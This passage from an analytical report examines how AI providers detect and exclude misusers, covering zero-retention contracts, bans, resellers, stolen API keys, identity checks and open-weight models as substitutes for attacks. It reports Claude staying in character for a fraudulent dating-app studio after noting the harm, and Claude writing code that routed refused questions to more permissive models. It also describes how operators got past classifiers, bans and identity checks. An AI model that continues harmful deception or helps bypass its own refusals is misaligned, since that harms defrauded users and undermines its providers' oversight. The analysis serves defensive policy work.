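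The link between lateral movement and risk is probably partly built into the score, because an attacker who is already inside a network will tend to get more points for damage. A more serious limitation is that the sample included only accounts that Anthropic had banned. Testers hired by companies to break into their networks also use lateral movement. The study can help Anthropic decide which attackers to pursue first, but without a comparison group of honest customers, it cannot show how well the same signals separate attackers from testers.

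### Misuse that no single request reveals

A case in the September report shows how much a provider can see when an operator relies on it heavily. A French digital advertising agency, LKM Company, used one Claude account to write for about 70 fake news sites. The sites had invented reporters, and more than 300 fake accounts on X promoted their articles. Claude rewrote real news stories with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. To a reader, the sites looked like unrelated local newsrooms in several countries, but Anthropic could see that one customer was writing for all of them. The sites' shared hosting confirmed the connection.

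Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build a real audience. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those investigators examined drew little visible response. But the sites went up in mid-2025 and the report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the network had apparently been publishing for months before the ban. It may simply have been failing, as Anthropic says elsewhere in the report that influence operations often do. The case is good evidence that a provider can uncover a hidden network, but weaker evidence that the ban prevented much harm.

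The dating apps were harder to recognise. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as having only human profiles, but Claude played the characters in about three-quarters of the profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person. Users paid to keep writing. The studio hired people for video calls, which Claude could not make, and used other companies' models to edit pictures and suggest replies for those workers to send.

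The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, which Anthropic permits, but the users did not know they were using one, and nothing in the conversations revealed this. Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that the investigators sampled. In a few, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but continued anyway. A longer record of the conversations would not have helped much, because the fraud lay in the apps' advertising and billing. Account signals were more useful, because nearly all the studio's accounts came through Chinese proxy networks, which Anthropic often shuts down without having to find out what the customers are doing.

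A third case falls between these two. A procurement manager at a design bureau in Moscow used Claude to look up suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Any purchasing department does the same, and Anthropic says each request looked mundane. But the manager also had Claude write briefings for a director, and these openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anyone who read the account's full history could see the purpose, but a classifier that judged one request at a time could have detected it only from the briefings.

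### Biology and the limits of reading

Biology is harder still, because even a complete record may not show whether the work is dangerous. The September report describes five cases and withholds the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries. Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers meant harm. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The New York Times that this is "an incredibly nuanced situation" and that nobody announces a plan to build a biological weapon.

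In one of the five cases, the safeguards worked roughly as intended. A researcher in an unsupported country spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on bird flu. Because classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, the researcher did all of it on two of the company's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. The safeguards did not stop the researcher but did limit the help available. This kind of control works only while the models with light safeguards are too weak to matter, and Anthropic itself assessed whether they were.

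Three other projects met little or no resistance. One customer of a reseller used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to make the virus less harmful, although the same knowledge could be used to make it more harmful. Two more researchers worked on toxins under state-supported programmes, largely in search of medicines. The classifiers worked as designed here too, because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and this was original work by specialists. One of the two told Claude to describe certain substances vaguely in official progress reports.

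Anthropic eventually banned both toxin researchers for using Claude from an unsupported country. It could apply that rule without deciding whether the science was dangerous. But the rule would not have applied to the same project in a country Anthropic serves, and it would also block a lot of harmless work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

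Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, in which the provider checks who the customer is and where they work before answering any requests. This suits cases in which the request is ambiguous but the customer's identity is clear. However, the people in these cases were working scientists, some with state funding, so they might have passed a credentials check. Anthropic recalls the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, in which most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Those researchers could have answered a vetting officer honestly without revealing the programme's real purpose.

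Vetted access also gives thieves a reason to attack whoever has it. A Russian-speaking criminal group targeted about thirty AI companies in four days, and its stated goal was to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group stole keys from at least one company but did not get access to the model.

### Customers whose data the provider does not keep

A provider can count flags or read an account's history only if it has kept the text. Many business customers have zero data retention contracts, which forbid the provider from keeping a request or its answer once the answer is returned. Classifiers can still block a request. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that current checks on these customers judge each interaction individually, and that some serious risks only become visible across several. Under such a contract,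 a provider could miss the Moscow manager's purpose unless a classifier caught one of the briefings.

Anthropic tried to close this gap in June 2026 by keeping all text sent to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, even for customers with earlier agreements to the contrary. According to AWS, customers on Amazon's cloud had to agree to share data with the provider before they could run either model. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a consultant who works closely with Anthropic describing an "almost allergic reaction" among companies.

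Their objections were practical as well as emotional. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many customers must follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents, inside financial information or drug safety reports. A business that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite its contracts. Some executives also feared that their trade secrets would help a provider build competing products, although OpenAI and Anthropic say that they do not train on business customers' data without permission. Storing confidential text in another place also creates another opportunity for theft.

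Anthropic, however, argued that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and that stolen keys are hard to notice without a record of how the real owner behaves. In one of the five biology cases in its report, a platform that served dozens of researchers in unsupported countries sent their requests through a zero-retention service to hide the content. A classifier still blocked every request connected with the grant application that first attracted attention, which was enough to start an investigation.

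CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic relaxed the requirement less than three months after introducing it. The headline slightly overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets 30 days of retention as the default for the strongest models in late November, with a temporary exemption for eligible businesses. Both companies are now introducing systems meant to search for patterns across requests without letting their staff read the requests.

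| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who receives an alert | Can the provider's staff read the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes, and the company logs their access |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer's security team | No |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | The customer in full; OpenAI learns only the type and severity | Only if the customer shares it |

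*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on 25 November that Anthropic had launched a public beta of its system. OpenAI was testing its own system with early customers in August.

Anthropic's system sends the alert to the customer. If a bank employee misuses Claude or a thief steals the bank's key, the bank's security team is well placed to deal with it and has good reason to. But if the customer is itself the wrongdoer, the alert warns the wrongdoer. Anthropic reduces this risk by choosing which organisations are eligible, and its real-time classifiers still apply to everyone. OpenAI's design lets OpenAI act against a dishonest customer, but based on a label that none of its staff can check. When most flags are false, such a label is a poor reason to cut off a customer such as a hospital.

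Strict retention can also defeat its own purpose by driving customers away. Forlini found companies considering open-weight models that they could run themselves, partly because they worried about their data. If a customer leaves for that reason, the provider can no longer see any of that customer's traffic. For a large company with a competent security team, a system that alerts the customer is probably better than strict retention. The case for such a system is much weaker for small software firms and resellers that pass on requests from people they hardly know.

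### How far to trust the providers' reports

Almost everything known about these cases comes from the company that sold the model, chose which cases to publish and judged its own response. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". Combs also mentions accusations that AI companies stir up panic to show off how powerful their models are.

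The complaint is stronger for some cases than others. Anthropic published a sample of the fake news sites and their accounts on X, so anyone can confirm that they existed. Outside investigators had independently identified some of the same operators. Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, described one surveillance company's product in 2023, and Microsoft published an account of a Russian group's attacks through hotel wifi in July 2026. These sources support the claim that the operations were real, but they don't show what Claude contributed or how much a ban achieved. Outsiders cannot check the biology cases at all, because the report leaves out the names and places.

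Anthropic also has an interest in the reports' conclusions, which favour keeping customers' data and vetting customers, and reflect well on its newest models. The September report says that the only misuse involving Fable or Mythos was one attempt to copy a model's abilities. But Fable went on sale on 9 June, so it was available for less than three of the nine months the report covers, and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos throughout. The report also warns that its cases are the most notable ones and not typical, so they cannot show how common any kind of misuse is.

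The best-supported finding is that checking each request on its own misses some serious misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both say so, although they disagreed about retention in August 2026. OpenAI was then trying to win over customers who disliked Anthropic's retention rule, so it had little to gain by admitting a weakness in the terms it was offering.

The reports do not show how much misuse the providers miss. Anthropic's own detection misses some cases, since two influence operations came to light through tips. An outside group could estimate the detection rate by finding operations that used Claude and asking Anthropic how many it had already banned. If researchers found 20 and Anthropic had caught 12, the rate would be about 60%, provided the researchers' methods did not favour the cases that were easiest for Anthropic to spot. This would require Anthropic to disclose every tip it received,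 including those about accounts it had already closed.

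## Whether a banned operator stays out

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. This figure is a poor measure of how many people lost access to Claude, because one operator can hold many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a single reseller network that had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, of the kind of network Chinese developers used to copy Claude's abilities. If Anthropic banned all of those accounts and the network replaced them, the total would rise by more than 20,000, but nobody would have lost access.

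Banning an account disables one set of credentials, but the operator can return under a new identity, through a reseller or with credentials stolen from another customer. The fourth premise in the case for hosted models requires excluding the actor, which means that the person or organisation behind the account can no longer use the model by any route.

### A platform that returned within days

One biology case in Anthropic's September report was the platform that hid life scientists' requests behind a zero-retention service. A grant application in May 2026 exposed the platform. It proposed enhancing the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus at a military research institute. Anthropic banned every account it could connect to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relays that disguised the platform's location, and shared its findings with governments and the other AI companies affected.

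Anthropic did much more than close an account, but the platform's operator had access again within days. Within weeks, its developers were using consumer subscriptions under new names, and the researchers were still reaching Claude through zero-retention partners.

The platform's developers did, however, send more of the biology questions to other companies' permissive models, and they wrote a test that failed if Claude received a question it would refuse. Claude's refusals probably contributed more to these changes than the ban did, since the platform already had a fallback for refused requests before the ban. Claude wrote much of the new code, which the developers described as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit documents on the chikungunya research, which emphasised the functions the altered virus lost over those it gained.

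Anthropic learned from this later activity that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. Anthropic had failed to keep the operator out but could still watch it, though only through the accounts Anthropic found.

### Buying access from a reseller

Anthropic does not sell to customers in China, but a large resale trade has grown up there. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* calls the resellers by their Chinese nickname, "transfer stations". They forward a customer's requests from an account abroad and return the answers, charging as little as a tenth of Anthropic's prices. Their customers include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists. The resellers operate fairly openly. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were in this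 business.

Qian relied on desk research and informal conversations, so her account is better evidence of how the trade works than of its size. Few of the businesses do everything themselves. Some supply accounts, some run the forwarding service and others sell to the public. When a provider bans a reseller's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian writes that a replacement can be running within hours. A criminal who buys from the reseller may notice only a short interruption.

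Resale also breaks the link between an account and an operator. The provider sees the reseller's network address, and many people may use one account. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

Attackers use resellers too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It attributed the rise to attackers combining widely available attack software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency did not separate open models from resellers, so we can't tell from its statement how much of the rise depends on resellers.

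A banned operator who returns through an unofficial reseller may not get the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial resellers (17, according to Qian's summary) and found that many substituted other models. Access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the genuine service. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap "Claude" access, answered customers with a different model and stole their real Claude credentials. This fraud makes resellers less useful to criminals, although a criminal who notices it can try another reseller.

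### Using somebody else's key

A thief who steals a customer's key can sell it or use it for computing that the victim pays for. The key also helps hide the thief, because the provider's records attribute the activity to the key's owner. The extortionists who used a victim's key for about three weeks broke into a French retail chain with its help and probed a digital identity company. One of them also kept working on a shop for stolen payment cards.

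In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacker with political motives attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, so the hacker's requests mixed with those of the keys' real owners. The hacker broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors and members.

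If the police asked a provider who had used such a key, the billing records would lead them to the victim. The text of the calls can still reveal something about the operator, and Anthropic worked out the hacktivist's language, tools and targets. But a description of an operator is much less useful to an investigator than a name. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, also concludes that stolen access makes other crimes far harder to trace. Kirk works for Okta, which sells software for managing logins.

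A provider can't ban a thief who has no account of their own. It can disable the stolen key, but this may also interrupt the victim's business. Paubox's *Infostealer malware lets hackers hijack Claude user accounts* describes a gentler response to a series of thefts in 2026, in which malware copied login sessions from users' computers. Anthropic signed the users out, removed their saved payment cards, refunded fraudulent charges and told them what had happened. This cut the thieves off from only those sessions, and if the malware stays on a computer, it can steal the next one.

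The supply of stolen credentials is large. Okta's researchers examined one collection that appeared on Telegram in August 2026 and came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. It contained thousands of unexpired login sessions for technology and AI companies and dozens of working keys. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Google's investigators are starting to see a division of labour between credential thieves and resellers. One reseller charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a victim with a bill of almost $1 million, according to Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*.

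The Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies was less successful. It used its stolen keys in further attacks, but it tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased Claude model and all of them failed. This is probably because few people have access to an unreleased model, while huge numbers of customers hold keys to the models on general sale, which gives a thief many chances to find one. Anthropic is the only source for this case, and one group's failure is limited evidence, but it suggests that keeping a banned operator out is more realistic when a model has few users.

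### How much access a ban removes

Suppose an account lasts *D* days before the provider detects the misuse and closes it, and the operator then needs *R* days to replace it. (*R* is a time here, not a sum of money as in the earlier fraudster example.) The operator has access for *D* of every *D* + *R* days, a share of *D*/(*D* + *R*). The figures below are illustrative, not measurements.

| How long the account lasts | Access if replacement takes 3 days | Access if replacement takes 6 hours |
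|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 87% | 99% |
| 2 days | 40% | 89% |
| 3 hours | 4% | 33% |

If replacement takes three days, detecting misuse after two days instead of twenty cuts the share of time the operator has access from 87% to 40%. If a reseller can restore access in six hours, the same improvement in detection only cuts it from 99% to 89%. The share depends only on the ratio of the two times, so doubling *R* has the same effect as halving *D*. The 87% figure is plausible, since the extortionists' stolen key lasted about three weeks and the life-sciences platform came back within days, although these were different operators using different routes.

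Spare accounts make the operator more likely to keep access. If each account works 40% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of three works 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). But if the provider can link the three accounts and closes them all on the same day, they are no longer independent and the spares add nothing.

Gaps in access do the most harm to operators who need a model every day. The dating-app studio, for example, would have earned far less if its characters had stopped replying for three days out of every five.

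An intrusion takes much less time. Some of those in Anthropic's September report took two to three hours. In one, the attackers started with a single stolen developer credential and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. An operator whose account lasts two days could fit in 16 three-hour intrusions, so the 40% figure can be compatible with a great deal of harm. An account that lasts three hours is long enough for one. A ban after an intrusion prevents only later ones, so to stop an intrusion the provider has to refuse requests while it is going on.

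Large attackers can also make many calls in a short time. Sugue reports a theft in which the attackers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, enough for over 16,000 agent jobs of 30 calls each.

A provider can lower *D* by acting on weaker evidence, but then it closes more innocent users' accounts. The other options are to make accounts harder to replace or credentials harder to steal.

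### Checking who the customers are

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users to prove their identity, much as banks must establish who their customers are under know-your-customer rules. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and stores the documents and pictures, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

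These checks should raise *R*, because a banned operator can replace an email address more easily than a face. Qian is sceptical. She describes forged documents and artificial faces that have passed checks elsewhere, and middlemen who recruit people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person. As a precedent, she cites a black market in eye scans for Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that used the scans to identify people. Scans sold there for less than $30. If a verified Claude identity cost a similar amount, the price would hardly deter someone running a $50,000 fraud.

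The group that attacked the thirty AI companies had already gotten past identity checks on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, sometimes by tricking real people into completing them. The Claude checks also apply to only some users. Qian says she uses Claude from mainland China and has not triggered one.

These examples show that determined people can get past identity checks, but not how many others give up. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to compare how often banned operators returned before and after it introduced the checks. It would also have to count the honest users who failed the checks.

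Some honest users will fail the identity check because Anthropic refuses student cards, temporary paper documents and digital driving licences. They can retry and then ask the company for help, but someone whose only identity document is on their phone may be unable to pass. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports wider concerns about a few vendors collecting sensitive identity data, and says that Anthropic has not disclosed what share of users will face a check. The checks can also harm people who have never used Claude. Qian warns that a face sold or stolen for one check can be reused to open a fraudulent bank account, leaving its owner in legal trouble.

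Identity checks do little against stolen credentials, because the account's real owner has already passed them. They may even make theft more profitable by raising the value of a verified account.

A law that imposed the same checks on every provider would stop banned operators from choosing the least strict one. It would also have to cover companies that pass on other people's requests, because the life-sciences researchers reached Claude through such companies and checks on Anthropic's own account holders would not have identified them. Small software firms would then have to collect identity documents from their customers or pay someone else to do it. A law could limit this burden by requiring checks only for the most dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic recommends for advanced biology, where honest users have more reason to accept them.

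### Acting against whole networks

A provider that closes reseller accounts one by one gives the network time to replace them. If the provider finds what the accounts share, such as servers or payment details, it can close them together and cut off many operators at once. Anthropic often catches accounts like the dating-app studio's this way.

The effect may still be brief. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The life-sciences platform also survived the removal of its relays. In both cases, Anthropic raised the operator's costs without keeping it out, much as the complaints about spam pharmacies did.

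The campaign against counterfeit software did better because the complainants persisted and the card networks could punish the banks. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) argue in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the American government has the tools to go after the resellers. But the resellers take payment in yuan through WeChat and Alipay, where American card networks have no comparable power. Qian writes that the Chinese government is not especially motivated to stop the trade, even though most transfer stations break its registration rules. The accounts abroad are probably an easier target than the shops in China, because companies and police outside China can act against whoever supplies those accounts.

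Most of those who lose access in such a campaign will be ordinary users. *Real Money, Fake Models* attributes part of the demand to academics in countries the providers do not serve. Many of them submit papers to the major AI conferences and need the leading models for their research. A provider that judges a campaign by the number of accounts closed would count closing these researchers' accounts as a success.

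### Protecting customers' keys

Customers have to act fast when a key leaks. In one experiment, the security firm Entro Labs deliberately left working Amazon cloud keys on public websites (GBHackers, 2025). Attackers began examining them after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes at the earliest. A company that discovers a leak the next morning is probably too late. Automatic code scanning can find an exposed key sooner or prevent it from being published.

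Google's investigators recommend limiting which models each key can use and how much, capping spending, and protecting employees' logins with methods that phishing sites cannot capture. In some of the thefts they investigated, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day. A $2,000 daily cap would have prevented nearly all of those charges, but it would also have stopped the customer's own agents for the rest of the day. A thief who spreads modest use across many keys, as the hacktivist may have done, could stay below every cap.

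Kirk also recommends accepting a key only from known network addresses, so a stolen copy won't work from anywhere else. This protects better than a cap, but it inconveniences staff who travel and businesses whose servers change addresses. It also fails if the thief uses the key from inside the customer's own network.

Several victims in Google's investigations had never turned on an AI service. The attackers got into their cloud accounts and turned one on. Customers who don't use AI have no reason to cap their usage, so the cloud company would have to set a low default cap and make customers ask for more. This would delay some honest customers, but only when they first needed the service or suddenly needed much more of it.

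The evidence for these measures comes mainly from security companies' experience of break-ins, rather than from comparisons between customers who adopted them and customers who did not. Kirk reports that Okta has not yet seen passkeys, which tie a login to a person's device, in any of the fraudulent sign-up campaigns it tracks. This may mean that passkeys deter fraud, or only that few of the targeted services require them. Customers still have a strong reason to try key security despite the inconvenience, because it also protects them from being billed for someone else's use of their keys.

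## What a blocked operator loses by changing models

An operator who cannot get back to a provider's model, or finds it too expensive to try, can change to another model. This displacement is full when the operator does as much harm with the substitute as before. It is partial when the substitute is slower, makes more mistakes or cannot do some of the work. In a group of blocked operators, displacement is also partial if some give up.

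A blocked operator may switch to another hosted provider that refuses fewer requests or checks its customers less carefully. That provider still receives every call and could close the account. Switching to an open-weight model avoids this supervision only if the operator runs the model themselves, because any company that serves it can also read the calls.

### How much harm a restriction removes

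Suppose a share *s* of blocked operators switch to a substitute model and keep a fraction *r* of their effectiveness, while the others give up. If all of them were equally harmful before, a fraction *sr* of the harm remains and the restriction removes 1 − *sr*. With *s* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.7, it removes 44% of the harm. As the substitute improves and *r* approaches 1, the figure falls toward 20%, which is the harm the operators who gave up would have done. The fraudster in the earlier example, who would lose $5,000 of a $50,000 fraud by switching models, has an *r* of 0.9.

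The people who give up are probably not typical. If the fifth who quit are mostly dabblers who did only 5% of the harm, the restriction removes about a third of the harm (1 − 0.95 × 0.7) instead of 44%.

The formula also leaves out operators who return to the original model through a new account or a reseller and so lose almost nothing. If, of 100 blocked operators, 30 return, 50 switch models and keep 70% of their effectiveness, and 20 give up, the restriction removes only 35% of the harm (1 − 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.7).

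A provider cannot easily measure *s*, because it cannot observe operators after they leave. Tests of the models' abilities give a rough estimate of *r*, and a few investigations show how individual attackers choose a model.

### An attacker who settled on DeepSeek

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai who used DeepSeek's model to run attacks with little supervision. The hacker sent orders over Telegram to Hermes Agent, an open-source harness that called the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* dates the findings to 30 July 2026.

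The evidence is unusually good because the agent mistakenly put its entire working folder on a public web server while carrying out one of the hacker's orders. Unit 42 found the harness's settings, keys, lists of targets and logs of the agent's sessions there. A model provider would normally see only the parts that the harness sent to it.

The hacker used hosted models rather than self-hosting. Although DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, Hermes Agent called the company's servers directly. The hacker also set up models from four other Chinese developers, and reached the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through a proxy service that made the calls harder to trace.

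Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets, which the hacker attacked partly by hand and partly through the agent. The hacker is confirmed to have stolen data from three organisations and taken control of 11 other systems, all by hand. These are minimum figures, because the hacker had deleted a file listing an unknown number of further targets.

The autonomous attacks compromised nobody. In a session from 7 May 2026, the agent judged that too few installations of one software product were open to attack and chose a more widely used product. It found 25,209 installations of that product in China, sampled about 100 and identified three that ran vulnerable versions, but their settings blocked the attack. Unit 42 writes that the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes, which seems generous for a sample of that size. However, the agent did replace a failing plan, and Unit 42 found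 no further instructions telling it to do so.

The evidence that the hacker turned to DeepSeek's model after being refused is much stronger for OpenAI's models than for Claude. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests, and that after continued attempts it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. It disabled the account before Unit 42 contacted it. Unit 42 reports no refusal by Claude. The hacker's Claude Code history had only ten entries. Nine were checks of the model or connection, and one was a request to install software.

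Unit 42 infers that the American providers' controls "likely" pushed the hacker towards the most permissive model. But the hacker may also have chosen DeepSeek because it is cheap, is available in China, where Anthropic does not sell Claude, and was already in use in the hacker's separate project that sorted news about software flaws. Codex may even have contributed to the successful manual attacks. The hacker had given it full access to the folders where the attack tools were developed, but its conversation logs were missing, so Unit 42 could not tell what it did.

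The case is therefore good evidence that a hacker can run an attack agent on a laxer hosted service, but weaker evidence that a refusal caused the move. It provides little evidence about *r*, because nobody ran the same attacks with a stronger model for comparison. DeepSeek had the same opportunity as OpenAI to notice the activity and close the account.

Some criminals still want the best models. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attacker who said during negotiations that they had used frontier models, the most capable available. The agents quickly did work that would normally have taken human attackers about two weeks, which makes the claim credible even though an extortionist benefits from sounding formidable.

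### Ordinary attacks need only an adequate model

In its November warning, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) named cheap open models alongside illegal resellers. Of the two, only resellers give attackers access to the hosted models. The agency did not say how many of the attackers had ever lost an account.

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* concerns ready-made harnesses that security testers developed and attackers have adopted. The most prominent is Artex. According to Martin, attackers reportedly used it to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC found that these harnesses work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

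But the agency also found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. If an attack consists of checking thousands of systems for well-known mistakes, an adequate model that can run continuously may do nearly as well as the best one. For this kind of work, *r* could already be close to 1, even if the capability gap on hard problems is large.

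An operator who changes models also keeps the harness. Anthropic reports that PentAGI, another public attack harness, reproduces much of what a state-linked group had to build for its 2025 campaign. The company's Frontier Red Team expects that harnesses will come to distinguish the most dangerous attackers more than their requests do. If so, a ban will take away less of what makes those attackers effective, though a harness still cannot supply an ability that the model lacks.

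The NCSC says that attackers who rely on these tools are noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Such practice protects a company whichever model the attacker uses.

### How far behind the substitutes are

Researchers usually measure the capability gap between open-weight and closed models by finding when the best closed models first reached an open-weight model's current score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used this method to measure hacking ability in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

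AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that usually require ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack involving about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading model for hacking even then. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer ranges than tasks, and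 because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than poor hacking skill.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, estimated a larger gap for the same DeepSeek model, V4 Pro: about 8 months behind the frontier across all the abilities it tested (CAISI, 2026). The research group Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months on its own general index since January 2026. But for hacking alone, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a longer lag for Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3.

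The newest estimates are for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released in November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind on 3 December. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences.

| Estimate | Open-weight models | What the researchers measured | Lag |
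|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking, on three ranges | About 5 months from the closed release to the open weights |

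Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test questions. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag across 17 benchmarks of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with secret ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises the scores without making the models equally good at unfamiliar work. This may help explain why CAISI, which uses some private tests, finds larger gaps than Epoch AI does. The lag also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

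The estimates also depend on timing. The gap shrinks when a strong open-weight model comes out and grows again with each closed release, so an average over five months will differ from a measurement taken just after a launch. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October, a month before it published the weights. The later date is the relevant one for an operator who wants to self-host.

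All these estimates describe the best open-weight models, which most operators cannot run at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year.

### What a lag in months means for an attacker

How much a five-month lag matters depends on which capabilities the closed models gained in that time. In July, CAISI and AISI jointly tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3. One test gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and measured how far they got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what the software runs, while the best models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. *r* was therefore close to zero for an attacker who needed that outcome.

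The gap was smaller on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

A patient attacker might make up much of that difference by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts succeed at least once about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), roughly the rate of the best models on a single attempt. But in practice, a model may fail at the same obstacle each time. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas on a real network each failed attempt would give the victim a chance to notice the attack.

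Low prices make repeated attempts more attractive. AISI calculated that one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Claude run, an attacker could buy about 70 runs with DeepSeek's model. The extra runs help little if the model cannot do a necessary step, but for simple attacks on many targets they could raise *r* above 1, since the same budget would cover more victims.

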